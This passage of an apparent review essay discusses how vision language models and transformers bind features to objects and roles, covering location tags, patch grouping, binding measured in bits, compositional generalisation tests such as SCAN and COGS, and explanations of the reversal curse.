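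*Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) tries to rule out misperception. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 96.5 per cent of the time when counting all the shapes in a scene and 95.9 per cent of the time when classifying a single cropped shape, but only 72 per cent of the time when counting the shapes of one class. The paper concludes that most counting errors don't come from missing or misreading single shapes. That doesn't quite follow, because a model that independently misread 4.1 per cent of shapes would misread at least one in 28 per cent of scenes with eight shapes, and the scenes had up to 50. The conclusion holds only if the misreadings are concentrated in a few scenes.

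Some benchmarks hardly test vision. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) replaced the images in a set of part-whole questions with plain grey, and six models still answered 66 to 95 per cent of the questions correctly.

### The cost of reusable features

Frankland, Webb and Cohen argue that people can take in only a few items at a glance because the mind reuses the same codes for different objects, which helps it generalise but limits how many objects it can process at once. If a network represents red in the same way for every object, whatever it learns about red things applies to new ones. But when it processes several objects at once, they share the same feature codes, and if the network simply adds up the features, it loses track of which colour goes with which shape. Two objects that differ in colour and shape allow 2 possible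 pairings, and six allow 720. Processing the objects one at a time removes the ambiguity.

Campbell and colleagues apply the argument to vision language models. A conjunctive code would not confuse a yellow X with a yellow triangle, so they take binding errors as a sign that the models have reusable features. They also expect that further training on crowded scenes could help only by making the features less reusable. This seems too strong, because a tensor product reuses its feature vectors while keeping the pairs apart, and a vision transformer can keep objects apart in separate patch vectors. The argument applies best where a model combines many objects in a single vector, or where attention mixes them.

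In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B reuses features. They gave it images of single letters in four colours and four shapes, and compared its vectors for the 16 combinations. In a compositional code, two letters that share a colour or shape have more similar vectors than two that share neither. In a purely conjunctive code, sharing one feature makes no difference, so the vector for a red L is no more similar to that for a red T than to that for a blue T. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

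If sharing one feature counts as a similarity of 0.5, the two ideal patterns have a correlation of 0.63 with each other. A purely compositional code would therefore also score 0.63, so this score doesn't mean that the code is partly conjunctive. Tensor products could also produce a pattern close to the compositional one. If any two different colour vectors have a similarity of 0.5, and any two different shape vectors do too, their products have a similarity of 0.5 when they share one feature and 0.25 when they share none. This pattern has a correlation of 0.97 with the compositional one, so the 0.93 doesn't rule out tensor products. The experiment is good evidence that the model reuses features, but it doesn't show how the model combines them.

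When the model searched for a target among many letters, it attended mainly to letters that shared a feature with the target. These are the letters that would be expected to cause interference.

### Looking at one object at a time

If the trouble comes from processing objects together, processing them one at a time should help. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied Molmo-7B, a model trained to "point" by writing the coordinates of each object before it answers. Although its attention was not trained directly, layer 19 attended to each object as the model wrote that object's coordinates. Replacing the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another made the model more likely to write the other object's coordinates, so the attention was guiding where the model pointed.

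They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on scenes with 50 letters. Some copies (the direct models) had to answer at once, while another (the pointing model) first wrote the position, shape and colour of each letter it checked. Both kinds learned to find a single target almost perfectly. When the test scenes contained more targets, which should have made the task easier, only the pointing model remained accurate. In a counting task, the models trained on at most ten objects and were then tested on 11 to 15. The pointing model still did well, but the direct models' accuracy fell to zero.

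Serial processing can therefore work as a remedy, but the pointing model also received much more information in training. Its examples listed the position and features of many objects, while the direct models were given only a final answer. Writing a list also turns the visual problem into a textual one, because each colour appears next to its shape in the model's output. On photographs, both kinds of model struggled even with numbers of objects they had seen in training.

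### Location as a binding tag

Language models can tag entities by order of mention. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that Qwen2-VL-7B uses an object's position in the image in much the same way. They gave the model an image of coloured shapes and a caption describing all but one, and the model had to describe the missing one. Around layers 19 and 20, the vector at the end of the caption mainly reflected the missing object's position. It clearly reflected the object's colour and shape only in layers 23 to 27.

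Activation patching supports this order of events. Suppose an image has a blue triangle on the left and a green circle on the right, and the caption mentions only the triangle, so the next word should be "green". A second image swaps the objects' positions but keeps the same caption and answer. The researchers copied the outputs of attention heads at the end of the caption from the second run into the first. Copying a head that carries the colour should change nothing, but copying one that carries the location should direct the model to the left and make it output "blue", which is wrong for both images. Heads in layers 18 to 21 pushed the answer towards "blue". Other heads, mostly in layers 21 to 27, then retrieved the features from the image patches at the indicated location.

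As with binding tags in text, the location tags can be swapped by addition and subtraction. Assouel and colleagues averaged the difference between the keys at places *A* and *B* over many images:

*D* = mean(*K*_B − *K*_A)

They added *D* to the keys of the object at *A* and subtracted it from the keys of the object at *B*. When they did this from layer 21 onwards and asked for the colour of the shape at *A*, the model gave the colour of the object at *B* in 93 to 99 per cent of cases.

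The tags were weaker in scenes where objects shared features. In a four-by-four grid, the model described the missing object correctly 79 per cent of the time when the objects were varied and 59 per cent when they shared features. The researchers then replaced the vector at the end of the caption with an average from varied scenes in which the missing object was in the same place. This raised accuracy from 59 to 70 per cent. The replacement encodes the missing object's position, so many of the errors must have come from selecting the wrong position. It remains unclear why shared features make that selection harder.

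*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* traces models' answers about spatial relations mainly to the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model does. The encoder spreads information about the objects' layout over many patches, including background ones. Strengthening this signal across the whole image corrected some of the models' mistakes on photographs. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) finds that the vectors of words naming objects also contain location tags, and that editing these tags changes the locations the model assigns to the objects.

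### Which patches belong together

A location tag is most useful if the model has already grouped the patches that make up an object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from two patch vectors, *x* and *y*, whether the patches belong to the same object. The best probe scored each pair as *x*ᵀ*My* + *b*, where *M* is a learned matrix. The table shows its highest accuracy for four large vision transformers.

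| Model | What it learned to do in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Give matching outputs for different views of an image | 90.2% |
| Supervised | Name the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |
| Always answering "different objects" | – | 72.6% |

All four have much the same architecture, so the differences suggest that grouping depends on the training task.

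A linear probe did much worse, and Li and colleagues conclude that the information is quadratic. But a linear probe would have failed however the model encoded which patches belong to the same object. The probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores together. If patches *a* and *a*′ are on one object and *b* and *b*′ are on another, the total for the pairs (*a*, *a*′) and (*b*, *b*′) equals the total for (*a*, *b*) and (*a*′, *b*′), so the probe can't score both same-object pairs above both different-object pairs. Each patch could still carry a simple tag that can be read only by comparing it with another patch's tag.

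Li and colleagues also tested the probe on an image of three red cars, two of them identical, and a red boat. The probe separated the individual cars in the middle layers but increasingly treated them as one object in later layers. It reads only part of each patch's vector. When the researchers shuffled those parts among the patches, a standard score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. They don't claim this proves a causal role, since that part of the vectors may also hold other information.

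Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbouring patches. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) separated the effect of distance from that of object size. For large objects, the probe on DINOv3, a newer model, gave two patches of the same object a 74 per cent chance of belonging together if they were less than three patches apart, but only 50 per cent if they were more than 22 apart. At equal distances, object size made little difference.

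Singal also found that the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Comparing patch similarity alone gave a gap only about half as large. An ideal object tag would be the same at a dog's nose and tail, and different for the dog next to it. Vision transformers seem to have something weaker, which groups nearby patches well but, over longer distances, partly reflects what kind of thing each patch shows.

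### Measuring binding in bits

Grouping patches is not the same as pairing features, and Huang and colleagues provide a measure for the pairing. They describe each scene with two lists. The feature code *F* records which features are present, and the object code *O* records which combinations are. The binding information in a representation *Z* is the amount by which *Z* reduces uncertainty about *O*:

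*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*)

Here *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the objects, in bits, before anyone consults *Z*, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Take four equally likely scenes:

| Scene | Features present |
|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | red, blue, square, circle |
| Blue square, red circle | red, blue, square, circle |
| Red square, red circle | red, square, circle |
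| Blue square, blue circle | blue, square, circle |

Identifying one of four equally likely scenes takes two bits, so *H*(*O*) = 2. A representation that holds only the list of features is enough to identify the last two scenes but not to tell the first two apart. It leaves one bit of uncertainty half the time, so *H*(*O* | *Z*) = 0.5 and *I*(*O*; *Z*) = 1.5. This representation binds nothing, yet it has 75 per cent of the maximum mutual information.

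Huang and colleagues therefore also calculate a corrected measure, which subtracts the information about the features:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*) = *I*(*O*; *Z*) − *I*(*F*; *Z*)

For the feature list, this is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 bits. For a representation that identifies every scene, it is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits, the most that binding can add here.

To estimate *H*(*O* | *Z*), they train a probe to predict which combinations are present and measure its average loss. This loss can't be lower than the true uncertainty, so a poor probe can only make the estimate of *I*(*O*; *Z*) too small. The corrected measure lacks this guarantee because it also depends on a probe for the features, and if that probe is poor, binding looks better than it is.

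In their images of 18 coloured shapes, *H*(*O*) was 39.9 bits, of which the features accounted for 7.0. The vector that summarises the whole image contained 19.4 bits about the objects, and the patch vectors together contained 36.8. A linear probe recovered almost none of the pairing information from the summary vector. A quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of entries, recovered 37.9 per cent on the corrected measure, nearly as much as a four-layer network.

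A restricted version of the quadratic probe had to use the same colour weights for all red objects, the same shape weights for all squares, and likewise for the other features. It recovered 15.5 bits, only 2.4 fewer than the unrestricted version. The summary vector therefore seems to represent combinations in a fairly regular way, rather than as a table of unrelated entries.

Location tags could explain these results. Suppose the summary vector is a tensor product representation in which each object's colour and shape are both bound to a tag for its place:

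*Z* = Σ (colourᵢ + shapeᵢ) ⊗ placeᵢ

Unbinding "red" returns the places of all the red objects, and unbinding "square" returns the places of all the squares. If the place tags are perpendicular, the dot product of the two results is the number of red squares. No fixed direction represents "red square", so a linear probe for red squares would fail, but a quadratic probe with shared weights would succeed. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation. A linear probe trained to predict the colour at a particular place could test it, and should succeed if the model uses such a code.

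The measure also varies with image difficulty. DINOv2's summary and averaged patch vectors held 45.0 per cent of the available binding information when the camera was low and objects hid one another, compared with 58.7 per cent when the camera was high. CLIP's share rose from 47.7 to 56.4 per cent when it received sharper images of the coloured shapes.

### What a spatial layout adds

Models appear to retrieve bound items from images much as they do from text, by first finding an address and then fetching the content. In an image, each patch's position in a two-dimensional grid provides an address from the start, whereas in text a model has to infer which entity a later fact belongs to. An object's colour and shape also tend to occur in the same patches, so a model can often pair them just by keeping the patches separate. Vision encoders generally have no causal masking, so it doesn't matter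 which feature comes first.

A location tag does not uniquely identify an object, because one object can cover many patches and two overlapping objects can share one. The tag also stops matching its object when the object moves, whereas an order index in a language model can stay with an entity throughout a story. A video of two identical balls trading places would be a good test. A model that tags only locations will lose track of which ball is which, and would need a tag that moves with each ball.

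## From representation to behaviour: new combinations and reversed facts

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted constituents to explain the ability to handle new combinations of roles and fillers. A model can fail at this even if it has separate, regular codes for the two, and it can succeed on some new combinations without such codes. Tests of behaviour are therefore needed alongside the evidence from inside the models.

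### Tests made of new combinations

SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, consists of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A network has to translate each command into actions, so "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three steps. In one version, the network trains on "run" alone and on commands such as "look twice and jump", and then has to translate "run twice and jump". In COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, a network has to translate English sentences into logical forms. It might train on sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "on the plate" is part of the object, and then have to interpret "The cake on the table burned", where "on the table" is part of the subject.

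Vegner and colleagues explain why scores on these tests are hard to interpret. When SCAN's designers split the commands at random, even a training set of 2 per cent of them probably contained every word in every position, so the test required only the weakest of Hadley's three levels of systematicity. The version with "run" comes closer to the strongest level, but simple modelling tricks can also produce good scores on SCAN. COGS scores can instead be misleadingly low. A revised version, ReCOGS, removed irrelevant symbols from the logical forms and broke an accidental link between a word's position and the number of its variable. The meanings stayed the same, yet the same models did much better on new sentence structures, so some of the earlier failures must have come from the notation.

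In 2023, Lake and Baroni responded directly to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They trained a standard transformer on thousands of small invented languages, each defined by a few examples in the prompt. In one, "dax", "fep" and "kiki" stand for discs of different colours, while "dax blicket" and "fep blicket" each stand for three discs of the matching colour. Because the model's weights stay fixed during the test, it must infer from these examples that "kiki blicket" means three discs of kiki's colour. Lake and Baroni reported that the model matched or exceeded people on this task, and described one version as perfectly systematic.

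That version does much worse on slightly different questions. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, kept one of the original languages and its examples but changed the phrase to interpret. Of 100 random phrases, the model got 51 right and 25 wrong every time, whichever words stood for which colours. One failure involved the pattern "*x* surround *y* after *z* thrice". The model could interpret it when *x*, *y* and *z* were all the same colour, one that the examples had shown only on its own. When *x* was a different colour, it gave the intended answer in 46 per cent of cases. The result ranged from 16 per cent when the colour shown only on its own was yellow to 62 per cent when it was green.

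The training rules all produced between two and eight discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the model could not learn a rule that repeats a disc nine times, or one that leaves a single disc as it is. They also trained a new model without any rules that produce four discs, and it could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times. They didn't test people on these problems, though it would be surprising if people had the same trouble.

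Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, looked at how new the original test problems were. If we ignore the arbitrary choice of words and colours, 179 of the 200 problems used a set of rules that had occurred together in the 100,000 training problems. The model could have memorised these sets and used the examples only to match each word to its rule. On its worst problem, the model answered 41 per cent of the questions correctly, often treating the word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice".

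These findings concern one small transformer. GPT-4 scored 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task in 2023, but there seem to be no published scores for the current leading models on any of these three tests. Small models trained from scratch are better suited to such tests because researchers can control which combinations are new.

### Regular vectors that don't extend to new cases

McCoy and colleagues use word2vec, a 2013 method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it, to show that compositional vectors do not guarantee generalisation. Word2vec is known for producing vectors where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen", so the vector for "queen" behaves like a sum of a part for royalty and a part for being female. But word2vec is a lookup table with a separate entry for each word. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, the table would have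 no entry for it, even though anyone could calculate a good one from the vectors for the other three words.

The regularity is a property of the finished vectors, not of the process that produces them. The same could be true of the language models that passed the withheld-pair test, since the test withheld pairs only from the data used to fit the formula.

A model can also fail after it has represented the relevant information. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, in which a transformer learned tasks that combined a few hidden variables. The researchers could decode the variables from the model's internal vectors, but the model still failed on new kinds of combination. It succeeded only after they added a component that took the decoded variables as input.

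### When a tiny model learns to bind

Ootani (2026), in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, studied such a failure in models small enough to test on every possible input. Each scene has one object on the left and one on the right. Each object has one of four colours and one of four shapes, which makes 256 possible scenes. The four questions cover the colour and shape of each object. Ootani trained models with 6,000 to 10,000 parameters on three of the questions, then tested them on the fourth, the shape of the object on the right.

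None of them could. Every model ended at or below the 25 per cent accuracy expected from guessing, whether it received the scene as text, as a clean code for each feature or as a code that mixed the features together. Making the models up to 25 times larger didn't help.

With the clean codes, a probe could identify the correct shape from the model's last vector about 95 per cent of the time. This is partly to be expected, because Ootani's models add the scene's code to every token's vector. Yet when the two shapes differed, these models named the shape on the left in 71 to 87 per cent of scenes. Changing the left-hand shape usually changed the answer, but changing the right-hand one had little effect. The models had learned to report the shape on the left, even when the question was about the right.

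The models improved when Ootani moved some examples of the fourth question into the training data. With a fifth of the examples, models that received text or an easily readable code answered 82 to 96 per cent of the rest correctly, while models with the most thoroughly mixed code reached about 48 per cent. In another comparison, of four codes of the same length, accuracy fell from 93 to 34 per cent as the features became harder for a linear probe to read. So a code that keeps features easy to separate helps a model learn a new combination from a few examples, but isn't enough without them.

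Ootani points out that the training did not require composition. Three separate procedures, one for each training question, fit the data perfectly but do not determine an answer to the fourth question.

### A circuit that applies a rule to new items

Memorising separate procedures is much less useful when every problem gives the symbols new meanings. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, trained a small transformer on 10,000 problems of this kind, similar to those in the 2023 study. It solved 94 per cent of new problems, in which the particular combination of symbols and rules had not occurred in training. In one problem, A means red, B means blue and D means pink, and the rule S has a single example: "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink. The question is what "A S B" gives. The model's attention heads find the answer in three steps:

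1. Unbind: in the example, pink belongs to D, the third symbol, and blue belongs to B, the first. The output therefore follows the pattern third, first, third.
2. Rebind: in the question, the first symbol is A, which means red, and the third is B, which means blue.
3. Produce: applying the pattern to the new colours gives blue, red, blue.

The last step works by matching positions. A query carries a position from the example, such as "third", and attention selects the colour in the question whose key carries the same position. When Tang and colleagues swapped the positions in the keys, the main output head attended to the wrong colour, as predicted. Accuracy fell only to 76 per cent, because other heads perform a similar function. The positions act as roles and the colours as fillers, and the same procedure works for many rules. Linear probes detected no code for the rules themselves, so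 the model seems to apply each rule by following its example.

This is the kind of structure-sensitive process that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but the circuit depends on a fixed layout. The rule's symbol came second in every training problem, and moving it to the front, so that "A S B" became "S A B", reduced accuracy to chance. A model can therefore treat the items in a rule as variables without treating the rule's form as a variable.

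### Facts that work in one direction

In these tasks, the prompt supplies the pairings. A language model also learns pairings in training and stores them in its weights, but it often fails to retrieve them in the reverse order. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. They trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. A model trained on the sentence in this order can say what she directed, but can't name her when asked who directed it.

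Swapping the names in a sentence can change its meaning, as "Mary loves John" is a different fact from "John loves Mary". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines a valid reversal through an inverse relation. The reverse of "Tom's wife is Mary" is "Mary's husband is Tom", which states the same fact.

Models do far better when the original sentence is in the prompt, since they can look up the earlier tokens, but a fact stored in the weights has no such tokens. Suppose one layer stores the fact as the outer product *ba*ᵀ, where the unit vectors *a* and *b* stand for Barrington and the film. Given *a*, the layer returns *b*. Given *b*, it returns *b*(*a* · *b*), which is zero if the vectors are perpendicular. Multiplying *b* by the transposed matrix, *ab*ᵀ, would return *a*, but a transformer layer doesn't use its weights in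 reverse. A network can unbind a tensor product in both directions only if it can multiply by both the matrix and its transpose.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer. Training only on forward facts leaves the weights for the reversed facts at zero. But a language model also learns from many facts that appear in both directions, so it could in principle learn the general rule that if A is B's husband, B is A's wife. The theorem doesn't explain why the model fails to apply such a rule to a new couple.

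### Is the reversal curse a binding problem?

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained transformers on two groups of invented facts. The training data included both directions of every fact in the first group but only one direction of each fact in the second, and they tested the models on the missing directions. When each person or thing was represented by a single vector instead of a name, the models learned to reverse facts. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.975. Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, with each token occurring in ten names. Accuracy on reversed facts was 0.0 per cent, whatever the model's depth.

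They propose two causes. One is inconsistency between the vectors the model uses for the same person. When Tom Smith is the subject of a sentence, the early layers build a vector for him from his name, but when he is the answer, the late layers have to produce a vector that leads to the word "Tom". Ordinary training doesn't force these two vectors to be alike, so what the model learns about Tom Smith as a subject may not help when he is the answer.

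The other cause is entanglement, which occurs because different names share parts. Let *a* and *b* be the vectors for two people, and let *α* and *β* be the activities of the hidden units that produce them. If *g*ₐ and *g*_b are the gradients of the error with respect to the two vectors, a training step of size *η* changes *a* by

Δ*a* = −*η*(‖*α*‖²*g*ₐ + (*α* · *β*)*g*_b)

The first term is the intended correction. The second comes from the other person and is zero only if the two names activate no units in common. Tom Smith and Tom Jones probably share some units, so learning a fact about one also shifts the vector for the other.

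Wang and Sun tested this account by removing each cause in turn. To reduce inconsistency, they used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which here predicts the vector that the early layers would build for the answer, rather than the answer's name. The models could then reverse many facts, but they did worse with more depth and more overlap between names. When each token occurred in 20 names, some of the deeper models scored near zero. To reduce entanglement, they added a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units are active at a time, so that each name has almost its own entry. This improved the results considerably, while a wider ordinary network with about as many parameters improved them only a little. The memory layer did not help without JEPA.

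In further tests, these changes let a model combine stored facts such as *X* = 5, *Y* = 3 and *X* + *Y* = *Z*, and work out other values from the result. On large problems, it did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two early-2025 models that were given all the facts in their prompts.

The experiments make a good case that inconsistency and entanglement can prevent a model from reversing facts. But Wang and Sun removed these problems only from small models, so the results don't measure how much either contributes in a large language model. The remedies also require knowing where the model forms its vectors for entities, and they assume that each entity has exactly one name, which no other entity shares. Wang and Sun acknowledge that this is far from a general solution.

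### Word order and separate entries

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, blame word order instead. They trained small language models on invented family facts and separated the order of a question from its meaning. After learning that A is the father of B, a model might be asked:

- Who is the son of A? This requires knowing that "son" is the inverse of "father", but the question still goes from A to B.
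- Who is the father of B? This uses the original relation, but goes from B to A.

Under good training conditions, models answered more than 95 per cent of questions of the first kind correctly, but did far worse on the second. Although they had learned the inverse relation, they could not retrieve the fact in the other order. The gap almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders. It was also nearly absent in a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text.

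This rules out a failure to learn what "father" and "son" mean as the main cause. But order can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Sun's models also worked from left to right, and they learned to reverse facts when each entity had its own vector. Order may matter so much because of inconsistency. A question in the original order uses A as the subject and B as the answer, as in training, whereas a reversed question swaps their roles.

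Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what changes inside a model when training does fix the problem. One of their methods hides words and trains the model to restore them, so it sometimes has to fill in "Daphne Barrington" from the rest of the sentence. After this training on facts about invented celebrities, BERT, which reads text in both directions, answered 86 per cent of reversed questions correctly. Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary left-to-right model that received a version of the same training, answered 45 per cent correctly. Both scored zero when training never required them to fill in the first-named person.

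Even the successful models seem to store a fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal vectors at the point where the model gives its answer, and found that the two were far apart. They also trained a linear classifier to tell whether a step from one fact to another was a reversal. For Gemma, the classifier couldn't distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts. For BERT, it mostly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same entity. They found no sign of a reusable "reverse this fact" operation, though a nonlinear connection remains possible.

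Word2vec has regular vectors but cannot extend them. These models, by contrast, improve in behaviour but apparently still store the two directions of a fact separately. A test that counted only correct answers would not reveal this difference.

### Does the 1988 challenge still stand?

Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that it does, and that better test scores could not have changed this. They imagine a language with only four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A network can store all four as a list and behave perfectly. But if every mind that has one of these sentences has all four, the list doesn't explain why, since a network could just as easily store three. A symbol system with the parts *a*, *b* and *R* produces all four unless someone adds a rule to exclude one. They give the same answer to examples like Aizawa's machine, which could write "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John".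 Such machines are possible, but they need extra rules, so symbol systems are systematic by default.

The argument is effective against treating a benchmark score as an explanation, but less effective against the idea that varied training data could provide a similar default by making a role-filler code easier to learn than a list. Two results offer some support for this idea. Li and Webb found that small transformers developed variables only with a large enough vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues tested whether models could apply inverse relations to new names in a prompt. With the same number of training samples, accuracy was 13.5 per cent when each family's facts appeared in one wording and 95 per cent when they appeared in ten. They caution that models might answer some of these questions by simple matching, since the prompts contain few names.

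Woydt and colleagues also think the challenge stands, but their objection leaves more room for experiments to settle the question. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can implement symbol systems, so a single network that behaves compositionally would not contradict them, but a learning method that reliably produced such networks would. Lake and Baroni's method doesn't meet this standard, because it fails when the rules change slightly. To meet it, nearly every training run would have to produce a network that handles new kinds of rule as well as new words.

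McCoy and colleagues make the best case for the other side, and see their results as evidence that networks learn symbolic structure on their own. Goodale and Mascarenhas write that connectionist explanations of systematicity have always relied on strong constraints built into the architecture, but McCoy and colleagues found role-filler structure in three standard types of network and seven language models, none of which had such constraints. The edits to GPT-OSS showed that the model uses this structure. However, McCoy and colleagues haven't explained why training leads to it, and word2vec shows that the structure need not extend to combinations absent from a network's training data.

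To address that gap, researchers could train many language models from scratch on text in which certain names never occur as subjects, while varying how many other names occur in both roles. They could then test whether each model understands sentences with the missing names as subjects, and whether a formula fitted to other sentences predicts its vectors for them. If the formula failed for these sentences, McCoy and colleagues would have to limit their claim to combinations seen in training. If both tests succeeded in nearly every model once enough other names occurred in both roles, and a theory of training predicted how many were needed, Goodale and Mascarenhas would have the kind of explanation they say is missing.
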